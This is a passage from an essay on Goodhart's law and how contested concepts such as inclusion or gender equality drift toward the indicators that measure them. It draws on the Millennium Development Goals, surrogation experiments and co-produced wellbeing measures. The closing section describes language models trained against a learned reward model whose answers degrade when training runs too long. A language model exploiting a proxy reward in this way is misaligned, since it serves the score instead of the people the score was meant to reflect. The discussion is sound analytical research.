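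Definitional drift is a change in people's understanding of a concept that follows what is measured rather than an argument about the concept. Critics of targets often claim that it happens, but they make the same complaint about several different processes.

### Four ways in which a concept can change

People may come to use a moral term to mean the indicator for it. For example, a new official might say that inclusion is up, meaning that more disabled pupils are in mainstream classes, without knowing that her older colleagues ever meant anything else by the word.

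People may come to value an indicator for its own sake, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In his account, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, typically a number, and starts using that version instead to decide what to do. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps. A head teacher who took the job to help disabled children may likewise come to plan her year around the placement rate. She may still give a full and thoughtful answer if asked what inclusion is.

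Institutions may change what they provide and measure to fit the indicator. An authority that pays for placement may stop training specialist staff and surveying pupils' friendships. Parents and officials might then still understand what participation means, and want it, but have nobody to provide it and no figures to show that it is missing.

Finally, users may revise the concept in response to arguments or evidence, which Gallie considered normal for contested concepts. Disabled adults might persuade defenders of placement that sharing a classroom was never enough by describing how lonely they were in mainstream schools. Reasons can also favour the indicator. If pupils from mainstream classes had more friends at 30, a defender of participation might sensibly give placement more weight.

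Revision for reasons is not a Goodhart failure, even when the revised definition matches the indicator. The other three processes can be, because pressure to raise the score may be enough to cause them. But two of them fit the usual model badly. Manheim and Garrabrant hold the goal G fixed and ask whether its relationship with the metric M collapses. When people come to mean or want the indicator, G moves towards M and the relationship gets stronger, so an analyst watching for a collapsing correlation would mistake the change for an improvement.

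### Intelligence, length and culture

Scientists have sometimes deliberately defined a concept by its measure. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He intended this as a modest starting point, though people now quote it as a joke about psychologists. He called the definition narrow and expected later research to extend it. He also thought a more technical term would have been better, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

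Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed, as a general rule, that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations (*The Logic of Modern Physics*). Einstein had shown that physicists had talked for centuries about distant events being simultaneous without saying how to establish this, and Bridgman wanted to prevent similar surprises. He accepted that measuring distance with a rod and with light rays then gives two concepts of length, which strictly should have two names.

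Bridgman's rule would protect against drift if people followed it strictly, because an authority would have to give its placement score a separate name. The danger comes when people adopt the measure as a definition but keep the old word and its public associations.

In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described what happens in such cases. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force largely unchanged, so people's attitudes move to a new object. Stevenson imagined a community that calls people "cultured" when they are widely read and know the arts. Its members come to admire culture, and then somebody announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. This is false as a description of how the community uses the word, but if the speaker succeeds, sensitive people will receive the admiration that used to go to the well-read.

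Stevenson allowed that a speaker can give a persuasive definition without being aware of it. Still, someone puts the definition forward, and other people can answer it. If an authority heads a column of placement rates "Inclusion" every year, its officials may never assert that inclusion is placement, so critics have no assertion to attack. Thick concepts are especially exposed to this because a word like "inclusion" also expresses approval, which gives the authority a reason to keep using it.

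### The Millennium Development Goals

The best-known attempt to document such changes concerns the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals. In 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted the Millennium Declaration, a statement of shared values and aims. A year later the UN published a plan for carrying it out, which turned some of the aims into the Millennium Development Goals. The list grew to eight goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators, with most targets due by 2015. The UN introduced the goals to harmonise reporting, but by 2005 it was urging poor countries to rewrite their national strategies to reach them.

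*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) summarises 11 case studies, each on one goal or target. The contributors looked at where the target came from, how it affected policy and the way people discussed the subject, and which other indicators the UN could have used. They studied effects at the global level, not in particular countries.

The project distinguishes two ways an indicator can have influence. It can serve as a standard of performance, which gives governments and donors a reason to act differently. It can also have a "knowledge effect", in which people's use of the indicator redefines the concept it was meant to reflect. The distinction matters here because a change in budgets is evidence that institutions are adapting to the indicator, but not that anyone has changed what they mean by the word for the concept.

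The effects varied widely between goals. Donors and campaigners took up some targets eagerly, while hunger and employment remained what Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call "poor cousins". But they report that every target diverted attention from other aims. The UN also sometimes changed an aim that governments had already agreed on. The World Food Summit of 1996 had promised to halve the number of hungry people, but the Millennium target was to halve the proportion. If 100 people in a population of 500 are hungry and the population grows to 750, the earlier promise allows 50 hungry people and the later one allows 75.

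### Gender equality

At the Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing in 1995, governments agreed on 12 areas of concern with 42 sub-themes, including violence against women, poverty and the portrayal of women in the media. The third Millennium Development Goal was to promote gender equality and empower women, but its one target was to end the gap between girls and boys in education. Its indicators were the ratio of girls to boys at each level of schooling, women's share of paid jobs outside farming, and women's share of seats in parliament.

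*No Empowerment without Rights, No Rights without Politics* (Gita Sen and Mukherjee, 2013) is the project's study of this goal. By its count, the Millennium targets and indicators covered 10 of 42 sub-themes, directly or indirectly. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that the third goal sidelined all but one of 13 points, so the size of the loss depends on how one counts. On either count, violence against women and unpaid care work were among the omissions.

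Sen and Mukherjee claim that policies for gender equality became synonymous with reducing disparities in education, but much of their evidence concerns funding rather than meaning. In 2002, donor governments gave 1.1 billion dollars to projects whose main purpose was gender equality, or 2.3 per cent of the 47.5 billion in aid that they could assign to a sector. In 2011 they gave 2.4 billion out of 84.8 billion, or 2.8 per cent. Organisations that work for women's equality received 0.4 per cent of aid in 2002 and 0.6 per cent in 2011, and the amount nearly tripled. These figures support the complaint that donors neglected such work. They don't show that the UN's goal made things worse, because the data begin after the goal was introduced and both shares rose.

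Sen and Mukherjee also supply evidence that the broader concept survived. In 2005 a UN task force on the third goal listed seven priorities, including sexual and reproductive rights, inheritance, the time women spend on chores, and violence. Sen and Mukherjee point to the Caribbean, where girls did better at school than boys but women did not get better access to jobs, income or political office. Nobody could make this objection if everyone who used the phrase "gender equality" had come to mean equal schooling by it. Any drift affected only some speakers, most plausibly those who met the subject mainly through the targets.

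### From reproductive rights to maternal health

The 1994 Cairo conference on population and development took up sexual and reproductive health, reproductive rights, the rights of adolescents and the responsibilities of men. The corresponding Millennium goal was to improve maternal health, and its target was to cut the maternal mortality ratio (the number of women who die from pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births) by three quarters between 1990 and 2015. According to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, Alicia Yamin and Vanessa Boulanger found in their study for the project that this reduced a politically contested agenda to a relatively depoliticised one.

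Yamin and Boulanger take their evidence about usage from the field's vocabulary. Researchers and aid agencies began to speak of maternal, newborn and child health, and a large international partnership formed under that name. The UN's 2010 strategy for the field addressed women's and children's health. Subjects that aren't about motherhood, such as partner violence, became less prominent in research and at conferences.

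Here, people shifted from talking about "reproductive rights" to talking about "maternal health". "Maternal health" meant roughly the same in 2010 as in 1994, and "reproductive rights" kept its meaning among the people who still used it. Replacing a term is easier to notice than redefining it, but it can do as much harm. For example, a discussion of safe childbirth largely leaves out women who want to avoid pregnancy.

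The indicator also changed how institutions worked. Experts knew that maternal mortality ratios were very hard to measure, which made them an unreliable guide even to maternal deaths. Once countries had to report the ratios, agencies had a reason to invest in ever more sophisticated statistical models of poor data, and in many places the record systems that clinics need for planning languished.

The order of events suggests that the indicator was not to blame for everything. The Millennium Declaration did not mention sexual and reproductive health, so politicians had left the subject out before anyone chose the indicator. Campaigners later got part of it restored when the UN added a target of universal access to reproductive health in 2005. The UN settled the target's indicators in 2007.

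### What the case studies can prove

In *Defining Development in the 21st Century*, Fukuda-Parr (2013) makes the broadest claim, that the Millennium Development Goals became a convenient shorthand for the purpose of development. She compares the goals with three older conceptions of development: raising the productive capacity of poor countries, integrating them into global markets, and improving human well-being. Economists who hold the first conception ask whether a country can make more complex goods than it used to, and the goals contain almost nothing on that. Yet Fukuda-Parr observes that politicians defended their policies by warning that the goals would otherwise be missed, economists judged macroeconomic choices by them, and local campaigners cited them in budget arguments even when they were critical of the goals.

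This is good evidence of what people said, but it is less clear that they had changed their minds. A campaigner who thinks the goals are too narrow may still cite them because the finance minister has signed up to them. And if many people did change their minds, something other than the targets may have been the cause.

Although HIV looks like the clearest success, Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote that case study, argues that the movement against HIV mainly influenced the goals, rather than the reverse. Programmes against HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases did grow from 1 per cent of the aid that donor countries assigned to sectors in 1995–2000 to 7 per cent in 2007–2011. But activists had built a movement and won some funding before the goals existed, and the head of the UN's AIDS agency then made sure that HIV was on the list. Women's rights had powerful opponents regardless of what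 anyone measured. Sen and Mukherjee describe the resistance of religious conservatives at the conferences, and an American rule that denied money to groups offering advice on abortion.

The goals also applied to the whole world at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing the goals with one another helps a little. Hunger had a target and an indicator, but food became a leading political concern only with the price crisis of 2008, so measuring something is not enough to draw attention to it. The project's contributors judged each goal by how well it served human rights and human development, so they were likely to notice what it omitted.

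A researcher could instead look for a sudden change when the goals began. *The Role of Indicators in Promoting Gender Equality* (Taylor, 2018) did this for women's education, employment and political representation in sub-Saharan Africa, and got mixed results from data with little predictive power. Taylor was testing the goals' effect on women's lives, but the same method could test for drift. A researcher could count how often official documents explain gender equality in terms of violence or unpaid work in each year before and after 2001. A sharp fall, with no similar fall for a comparable subject outside the goals, would be much better evidence of drift than a close reading of the targets.

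The project's strongest causal evidence concerns how measurability decided what went on the list. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, in *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators*, draw on the testimony of Jan Vandemoortele, who helped write the goals. With few exceptions, a target stayed in only if experts had an agreed indicator and robust data for it. Democratic governance was left out because nobody could measure it, and decent work because it was too vague.

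A rule that requires an indicator will tend to exclude the aims that people argue about most. People who dispute what democracy is, for example, will find it hard to agree on an indicator for it. The testimony explains how democracy was dropped from the list, but it does not show that readers of the list came to think development had nothing to do with democracy.

### Managers and measures

Experiments can isolate a cause better than histories, though on a much smaller scale. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied managers in firms that translate a strategy into performance measures. They called the tendency to act as though the measure were the strategy "surrogation". They expected it to arise through attribute substitution, in which a person unknowingly answers an easier question in place of a hard one.

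In two experiments, managers were more likely to mistake a measure for the strategy itself, an error called surrogation, when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. Managers with several measures would have found it harder to mistake any one of them for the strategy, though they could presumably still mistake the whole set for it. A school authority could apply this by basing pay on placement, friendships and support together.

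A follow-up study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), tested whether involving managers in strategy selection reduces surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy were less prone to it but, unexpectedly, those who only deliberated about the strategy were not. If this carries over to schools, consulting head teachers about the meaning of inclusion may do little to stop them from mistaking the score for inclusion itself, unless they also have a say in the decision. However, people who choose a strategy may simply feel more loyal to it, and head teachers who are loyal to one conception of inclusion can still be narrow in other ways.

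The effect can occur without money. *Surrogation*, a later paper on measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause it, and that keeping measure and strategy apart takes more effort than confusing them. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it can't show that anyone confused measures with strategy.

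Surrogation is closest to value capture. The managers acted as though the measure were what mattered, but might still have defined the strategy correctly if asked. A firm's owners can say what their strategy is and correct a manager who has lost sight of it. Nobody has that standing in the school authority's dispute over inclusion, so the same confusion should be at least as likely there and harder to correct.

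### Blue dots and widening concepts

Concepts can also widen when examples of them become rare. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants about half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for others that share fell from 50 to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

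As blue dots became rarer in an experiment, participants widened their concept of blue. Warning them about the change or offering them money for staying consistent made little difference. When blue dots became more common, the concept shrank. Participants also widened their concept of a threatening face as such faces became rarer, and when seriously unethical research proposals became scarce, they rejected milder ones that they would have let through before.

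When something people are looking for becomes rarer, their concept of it can widen, and this can hide progress. If schools stopped turning disabled pupils away, parents might begin to count a missed birthday party as exclusion and report that exclusion was as common as ever. Human rights monitors may have raised their standards partly for this reason, as well as because they discovered more abuse.

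That possibility complicates Gallie's claim that people properly raise or lower their standards as circumstances change. One parent may reason that better-funded schools now owe pupils more, while another's standard has moved without her noticing. They look the same from outside because both complain about the birthday party, but only the first could explain why the same party would not have been worth a complaint 20 years ago. However, experiments in which people sort dots for an hour are a limited guide to what institutions do over decades, when critics can argue back.

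### How drift hides a failure

In the earlier calculation, policy C failed on every conception, and even the party with a weight of 0.6 on placement recorded a loss of 6. If that party's weight on placement rises to 1, it records a gain of 10 from the same policy.

The party might not notice anything odd during the changes. Suppose they happen in equal steps over five years, while the weight it gives placement rises by 0.08 a year and the other two parts split the rest equally.

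| Year | Placement | Participation and support, each | Weight on placement | Inclusion by the party's current weights | Inclusion by its original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 52 | 44 | 0.68 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 54 | 38 | 0.76 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 56 | 32 | 0.84 | 52.2 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 58 | 26 | 0.92 | 55.4 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 60.0 | 44.0 |

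The party sees a dip of about half a point in the first year and then a steady improvement when it uses its current weights, but the weights it started with show things getting worse every year. If the other parties' weights drift as well, everyone will eventually agree that policy C was a success. Failure on every conception is therefore a useful standard only if the indicator has not changed the conceptions.

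Statisticians who measure inflation have a related problem, because people's shopping changes along with prices. They can price the old basket of goods, the new basket, or both. An authority could similarly record each party's weights before it starts to pay for placement, and later publish the results under both the old and new weights. Here the two results differ by 16 points, the part of the final score that comes from the change in what the party means by inclusion.

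The comparison shows that the meaning changed, but not whether it should have. Old weights are not automatically better than new ones, and a party that learned something in five years would be right to abandon them.

### Telling drift from revision

One test for drift is whether anyone gave reasons for changing the definition. The UN's officials needed a list that was short, memorable and backed by data, and a focus on outcomes allowed governments to agree when they were bitterly divided over economic policy. These are respectable reasons for choosing targets, but they are not reasons to think that gender equality consists in equal schooling, or that development consists in meeting basic needs. Fukuda-Parr similarly says that the new definition of development did not come from a theoretical reformulation of the concept.

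People can also produce reasons after the fact. An authority that has paid for placement for ten years will easily find an expert who thinks placement is what matters. Officials in two towns might hold similar views of inclusion until one town begins to score placement and the other participation. If officials in each town later find the arguments for their own score persuasive, the scores probably influenced which arguments they accepted. If both groups converge on the same view, they are more likely to have learned something.

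Another test is whether the old exemplars still count. If an official no longer sees anything wrong with the boy in the empty office, a case both sides once agreed on, somebody should ask her why. But this test misses changes at the edges of a concept. Levari's participants never stopped calling the bluest dots blue. It can also raise false alarms, because people sometimes give up an exemplar for good reasons. Ancient Athens was long a standard example of democracy, but many people now hesitate to call it one because women and slaves had no vote. So when people drop an exemplar, whether we call it drift should depend on whether there is an argument for dropping it.

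The third test seems to me the hardest for an authority to fake: whether an objection can still defeat the indicator.

 

An interviewer can ask an official to describe a case in which the score rises and inclusion falls. If the official can't think of one, or finds the question confusing, "inclusion" probably means no more to her than the score. But a head teacher who understands inclusion and still plans by the placement rate would pass this test easily. To detect her reliance on the rate, one has to look at decisions, such as whether she has ever rejected a score-raising change because it would have been bad for pupils, or whether the authority has ever changed its formula because a critic was right.

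By this standard, the Millennium goals left the question of gender equality open. Taylor describes how UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, accepted the use of numbers but criticised the ones the UN had chosen. She argues that this approach gained critics a hearing they would not have got by dismissing indicators altogether. When governments replaced the Millennium goals with the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, the new goal on gender equality included targets on violence, unpaid care work, and sexual and reproductive health. The objection had succeeded, but only about 15 years after the UN published the first list.

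## Can an agreed procedure stand in for ground truth?

The officials who wrote the Millennium goals chose their indicators first and faced objections for the next 15 years. An authority could instead let the people whom a score will affect decide by a fair procedure what the concept means, and only then choose what to count. Researchers could test the indicator against the agreed definition. People who lost the argument would also have some reason to accept the definition, which they wouldn't have if the authority had simply announced one.

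How much an agreed procedure achieves depends on what it is for. The political philosopher John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with fair bets. A jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent woman, because her guilt doesn't depend on the verdict. In a fair bet, whatever outcome the dice produce is the correct one. A realist about inclusion will think that settling a definition is like a trial, so the participants can agree on the wrong definition, and an indicator that matches it perfectly can still fail to measure inclusion. Someone who thinks no conception is correct may see it as more like a bet. But even she would hesitate to tell a lonely boy that he is included because a fair procedure produced a definition that counts him as included.

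### Three ways to handle a thick concept

In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Alexandrova and Fabian argue in detail for such a procedure, using wellbeing as their example. They think researchers who measure a thick concept have three options: strip out the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, make the value judgment themselves, or leave that judgment to a political process that includes the people affected.

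The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended something like technical terms in 1961, arguing that a biologist can report that an animal is anaemic by an agreed definition without approving or disapproving of anything. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that scientists have a duty to study what matters to the communities that support them and to anticipate how others might misuse their work. An economist may use "wellbeing" to mean the answers to one survey question, but a minister who reads the results will probably take the word in its usual sense.

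Other researchers openly argue for a definition from their own convictions. Some defend questions about life satisfaction as democratic, because people can answer according to whatever they consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction is what they mean by wellbeing. The choice of definition can matter a great deal to respondents. Research on happiness in Britain found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Such a finding can redirect welfare spending, and officials might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit.

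Alexandrova and Fabian allow exceptions. Researchers can use a technical term in theoretical work far from any application, and they can choose a definition themselves if their result holds on every definition. Policy C failed on every definition, so an authority doesn't need a procedure to establish that it was a mistake. It needs one for cases like policy B, where the verdict depends on the definition.

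One recommendation for research close to policy is co-production, in which researchers share power over both the definition and the measure with staff and people who live with the problem. People who live with the problem know what it is like, staff know what will work in practice, and academics know the existing theories and tests. Together they decide what the concept includes, choose a scale or other format to represent it, and write rules for collecting the data.

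### How Turn2us defined thriving

Turn2us is a British charity that gives grants to people in financial hardship and helps them claim benefits. It wanted to know what thriving means for these people and whether its work helped them thrive, and it invited Alexandrova and Fabian to take part.

The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which 1,550 of its users answered. It asked what thriving meant to them, how they felt about standard theories of wellbeing, and what others misunderstood about people in their circumstances. A working group of 12 then took over, made up of four people with experience of hardship, five members of staff and three academics. They interviewed one another, and each spoke to at least one person from each of the other groups. After 23 interviews, the academics sorted the material into themes, which the whole group debated and revised until it agreed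 on a theory. The charity's directors and a workshop of 12 other people who had known hardship then commented on the theory. Most of the workshop's suggestions concerned the wording. Finally, the charity asked its newsletter readers for their opinion of the report.

The organisers tried to keep the discussion equal. People with experience of hardship received the London living wage for their time, and the chair drew up rules against domineering behaviour.

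Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents the resulting theory as a tree. The roots are material needs and the soil is justice, which together are the means of thriving. The trunk and branches are the process, in which people grow in their own ways, and the leaves and flowers are the outcomes.

When Alexandrova and Fabian published their account, the group had some possible questions but no validated scale. The charity had found surveys of people's capabilities too burdensome for anyone desperate for money, while standard wellbeing questions barely detected the effects of its help. It concluded that its various services needed different measures, and wanted these to develop as staff used the theory. The project is good evidence that a mixed group can agree on a demanding concept, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can check an indicator against that concept.

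It is also hard to tell how far the agreement extended beyond the group. Only 17 people answered the closing survey. They gave the report an average of 4.06 out of 5 for reflecting their own thoughts, but readers who found it irrelevant had little reason to reply. Only the academics analysed the interviews, partly because the people with experience of hardship had neither the time nor the training to work through 80,000 words of transcript. One of these academics had already argued in print against defining wellbeing as happiness, and the academics found little place for happiness in thriving. That may be correct, but another analyst might have drawn a different theory from the same interviews.

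### Whose values, and for how long?

A definition that suits a charity's clients in one year may not suit them ten years later. Turn2us' *Our Model of Thriving* mentions further rounds of co-production, mainly to adapt the theory for other charities. Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic, who worked with a Canadian mental health provider, make revision part of the method in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement* (2024). According to Ohnesorge's *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025), scientists, staff and participants deliberate about which values should guide the choices that evidence leaves open. They revise those choices when they see how the service turns out, in what the project calls "ethical iterations".

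Repeated revision lets people correct a definition that seemed reasonable before they applied it. But it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, as changing standards did for human rights scores, unless someone also keeps scoring by the old definition.

Both projects consult people close to the measure, whereas the philosopher Andrew Schroeder would consult the public as a whole. On Ohnesorge's account, Schroeder fears that people will trust science less if researchers adapt their choices to particular groups. He would rely on the values of a democratic public or its elected representatives, excluding only anti-democratic values such as racism. For instance, he would build egalitarian assumptions into measures of quality of life, because most citizens hold egalitarian views about health.

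Whom the authority consults can reverse the verdict on a policy. Under policy B, placement rose by 30 points while participation and support fell by 10 each. Suppose 95 per cent of voters give placement a weight of 0.6, and 5 per cent agree with the deaf pupils who gave it −0.2. Each person splits the rest of their weight equally between participation and support. The average weight on placement is then 0.56, and policy B raises inclusion by 12.4 points. If the authority consults only disabled pupils, and half of them agree with the deaf pupils while the other half choose 0.6, the average weight on placement is 0.2 and policy B lowers inclusion by 2 points.

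There is a case for either group, since everyone pays for the schools and the pupils have to attend them. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that co-production may be unsuitable for national statistics, where the people affected are too many and too varied. Neither group's average describes the view of the deaf pupils, for whom policy B means a loss of 18 points.

### The history of earthquake scales

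Ohnesorge argues that these proposals all assume researchers can reach a sound quantitative scale by many routes, so that each group's values can determine which route they take. Nobody has defended this assumption, according to Ohnesorge, and physicists sometimes needed decades or centuries to develop a single scale that passed empirical tests. Ohnesorge uses "quantitative scale" to mean at least an interval scale, like that for temperature, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured.

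His test case is the size of earthquakes. Early seismologists measured intensity, which varies from place to place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria ranging from seismograph readings to general panic and great disaster. Seismologists often designed such scales with people in earthquake regions, who also sent in reports. The resulting maps showed where the danger was greatest. But the criteria didn't always rise together, and nobody could say whether the step from level III to level V equalled the step from VII to IX. Scientists studied intensity for about a century without turning it into a quantity.

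In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that relied on instruments alone. In simplified form, the magnitude of an earthquake is

M = log₁₀(A / A₀)

where A is the largest swing on a seismogram and A₀ is the swing that a standard shock of magnitude 0 would cause at the same distance. A swing 1,000 times the standard gives a magnitude of 3, and one 10,000 times the standard gives 4. Keiiti Aki later devised a scale based on an earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Scientists can measure moment consistently across regions and instruments, and have used it to discover details of the Earth's interior. But it gives one number for a whole earthquake, which is little help to a town deciding where to build. In this century seismologists revived intensity reports for such purposes.

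Ohnesorge concludes that researchers must often choose between quantifying a concept and following the values of the people affected. He still thinks measures should be politically legitimate and hopes to find another source of legitimacy, though he doesn't yet say what it would be.

One historical case cannot show that this happens often. Earthquakes also have a physical source, which seismologists could measure once they stopped asking about panic and damaged buildings. Inclusion seems to have no such source. If a psychologist found a precise quantity that varied with pupils' sense of belonging, defenders of placement would reply that it wasn't inclusion. Ohnesorge is right that nobody has shown the alternative to work, since the pilot projects concern wellbeing and mental health, which may not be quantities. But the intensity scales worked well for the people who helped make them, even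 without equal intervals. His objection therefore matters most where an authority needs more than an ordering.

### An interval scale, an ordering or a table?

Suppose inspectors place each disabled pupil on one of five levels of participation, from 1 (none) to 5 (full). One school has a pupil at level 1 and another at level 5, while a second school has two pupils at level 3, so both schools average 3. But the numbers show only the order of the levels, so the top level could be numbered 10 instead of 5 without changing anything the inspectors found. The first school would then average 5.5, and the second would still average 3. An authority that pays schools by their average level is assuming that the levels are evenly spaced, which nobody has justified.

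However, if every pupil in a school stays at the same level or moves up, the school has improved whatever numbers we assign to the levels. An ordering of the levels is also enough to show failure on every conception, but the weighted sums in the earlier calculations also require the intervals between levels.

In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn consider interval scales inappropriate for many social concepts, such as human welfare and the quality of a PhD programme. Following the sociologist Otto Neurath, they call these concepts *Ballungen*, after the German word for congested urban areas without clear edges. The things that fall under such a concept resemble one another in various ways but need not share any one feature.

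Cartwright and Bradburn suggest representing these concepts with a table of indicators. They describe a recommended European measure of social exclusion that has three tiers. The first contains seven or eight leading factors, few enough for non-experts to grasp. The second adds many more to make the picture more complete. The third allows for features that cause exclusion in one society but not in another.

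A table of indicators usually gives only a partial ordering of countries, because many do well on some indicators and badly on others. Cartwright and Bradburn think there is often no fact of the matter about which of these countries has more social exclusion, so the ordering is incomplete because of the concept, not a flaw in the measure. A weighted average would complete the ordering, but often only by constructing a new concept, and its designers would then have to explain why anyone should be interested in it.

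Tables are awkward to use. The American health programme Healthy People 2010 had 467 objectives, and nobody could see at a glance whether they showed progress overall. An official who has to divide a budget will want a single number. The school authority could pay by a simple formula and check the formula against an agreed table that, like the lunch survey, did not affect payments. The table would not settle every case, but it would expose a policy like C.

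### Dissent, revision and pressure

A participant can accept that a procedure was fair and still think its result was wrong. A group that must agree unanimously may do so by choosing words that everyone interprets differently. The Turn2us theory places justice in the soil of the tree, and people can agree that thriving depends on justice and still disagree about what justice requires. An authority could let dissenters write their own definition and also publish the results under that definition, but in some cases it would then have two standards, as it did before the procedure began.

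Technical experts can also undo an agreement. Alexandrova and Fabian point out that patients often help to design health questionnaires, but the statistical tests come last. If a question about an ability that patients consider crucial has the wrong statistical properties, the researchers may drop it. Alexandrova and Fabian would let other people take part in such decisions, and accept that the resulting measures could have weaker technical validity.

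Revising a definition becomes harder once people depend on the results. Cartwright and Bradburn describe how the US Census Bureau published alternative measures of poverty after a report by the National Academies criticised the official one. The Bureau expected one of the alternatives to replace it, but some 15 years after the Academies' recommendation, none had. This was because any change would make some groups look better off and others worse off, and no politician wanted the blame.

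Institutions sometimes revise an agreed procedure after people object to its results. The US National Research Council, which assesses PhD programmes, asked academics how important 20 objective characteristics were and used their answers to weight its indicators. When the ratings of many programmes conflicted with widely held views, the Council added a second measure based partly on reputation, which it had meant to avoid. It may have corrected a mistake or given in to departments that had expected to do better. The agreed procedure can't settle which, because the same complaint could have led to either.

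The Turn2us participants had little to gain from one definition over another, but head teachers whose budgets depended on the definition of inclusion would have a great deal to gain, and would probably send their most persuasive colleagues to the meetings. The authority might invite parents who were likely to agree with it, then cite their approval as evidence that the process was legitimate. Approval would then be an indicator of legitimacy, as easy to inflate as any other. Alexandrova and Fabian warn that participation can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of public relations. Drawing participants by lot would help, as would settling the definition before anyone knew which schools would gain from it, though everyone would know by the first revision.

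### Changing the indicator, or stopping

If no procedure can supply a complete standard, an authority might at least avoid pursuing one indicator for too long. One of two such remedies Neth considers is to replace the proxy whenever it begins to do harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's precise version of this remedy, the optimiser always moves resources from the feature where an extra unit adds the least true value to the one where it adds the most, and holds everything else constant. They proved that, given Compactness, this leads to the best state possible with the available resources.

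Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every feature at some point and to know how each affects true value. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. When the target is contested, the parties also disagree about how much value each feature adds for the money spent. If a point of placement costs the same as a point of participation, a party with weights of 0.6 on placement and 0.2 on participation wants to move money towards placement, while a party with those weights reversed wants to move it towards participation.

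Parties that weight the parts differently can still agree on where to move money if the costs differ enough. If a point of placement costs four times as much as a point of participation, giving up one point of placement pays for four of participation. The party that favours placement then gains 4 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the party that favours participation gains 4 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.2. With weights between 0.2 and 0.6, no party values a point of one part more than three times as highly as a point of another, so all of them will support moving money to the cheaper part whenever the other costs more than three times as much. This calculation requires an interval scale and agreement on the limits of the weights.

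Neth's other remedy is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because things may get worse immediately. But people need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Neth finds this remedy plausible for public policy, though he warns that harm may take time to appear and may have other causes.

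With a contested concept, the parties may see the decline at different times. In this invented example, placement rises steadily while the other parts of inclusion eventually get worse.

| Year | Placement | Participation | Support | Inclusion with 0.6 on placement | Inclusion with 0.6 on participation | Inclusion with 0.6 on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
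| 1 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 62 | 52 | 49 | 57.4 | 53.4 | 52.2 |
| 3 | 68 | 48 | 46 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 74 | 40 | 38 | 60.0 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 80 | 28 | 24 | 58.4 | 37.6 | 36.0 |

Two of the parties see a decline in year 3, when all three still consider the schools better than at the start. The party that favours placement sees no decline until year 5. If the authority waits until everyone agrees that things are getting worse, it will stop when two of the three parties rate the schools more than 12 points below where they began.

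It could instead stop as soon as any party reports a decline. The deaf pupils would then end the policy in year 2, when their own total falls to 48.2 while everyone else's is still rising. A party that opposed all mainstream schooling could end the policy in year 1. The rule would also give schools that lose money under the formula a reason to report a decline that hasn't happened, and schools that gain from it a reason to keep unhappy parents quiet. An authority could require evidence for each complaint, such as inspectors' records that pupils have moved down a level. This would make false reports harder, but it would not settle disagreements about whether the recorded change was for the worse.

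## What happens when machine-learning systems are optimised on such indicators?

A rule that stops a policy when things get worse is useful only if someone can detect the decline. Machine-learning researchers can often do this by training a system on one score, withholding a second, better score from it, and watching for when the second score starts to fall. This works well when everyone accepts the second score, but for a concept like fairness, that score usually reflects one party's conception.

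Training also puts unusual pressure on an indicator. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a deep-learning system means adjusting it until a chosen number improves, so the measure is by definition the target. A head teacher can ignore the inclusion score for a term while she deals with a leaking roof, but every adjustment made in training is meant to improve the chosen number.

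### The gold reward

Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers can't ask people to rate every answer. They collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and train a second model to predict those choices. This second model, called a reward model, scores the language model's answers during training. Researchers had often seen answers get worse when this training went on too long, but measuring the effect properly would have taken many human ratings.

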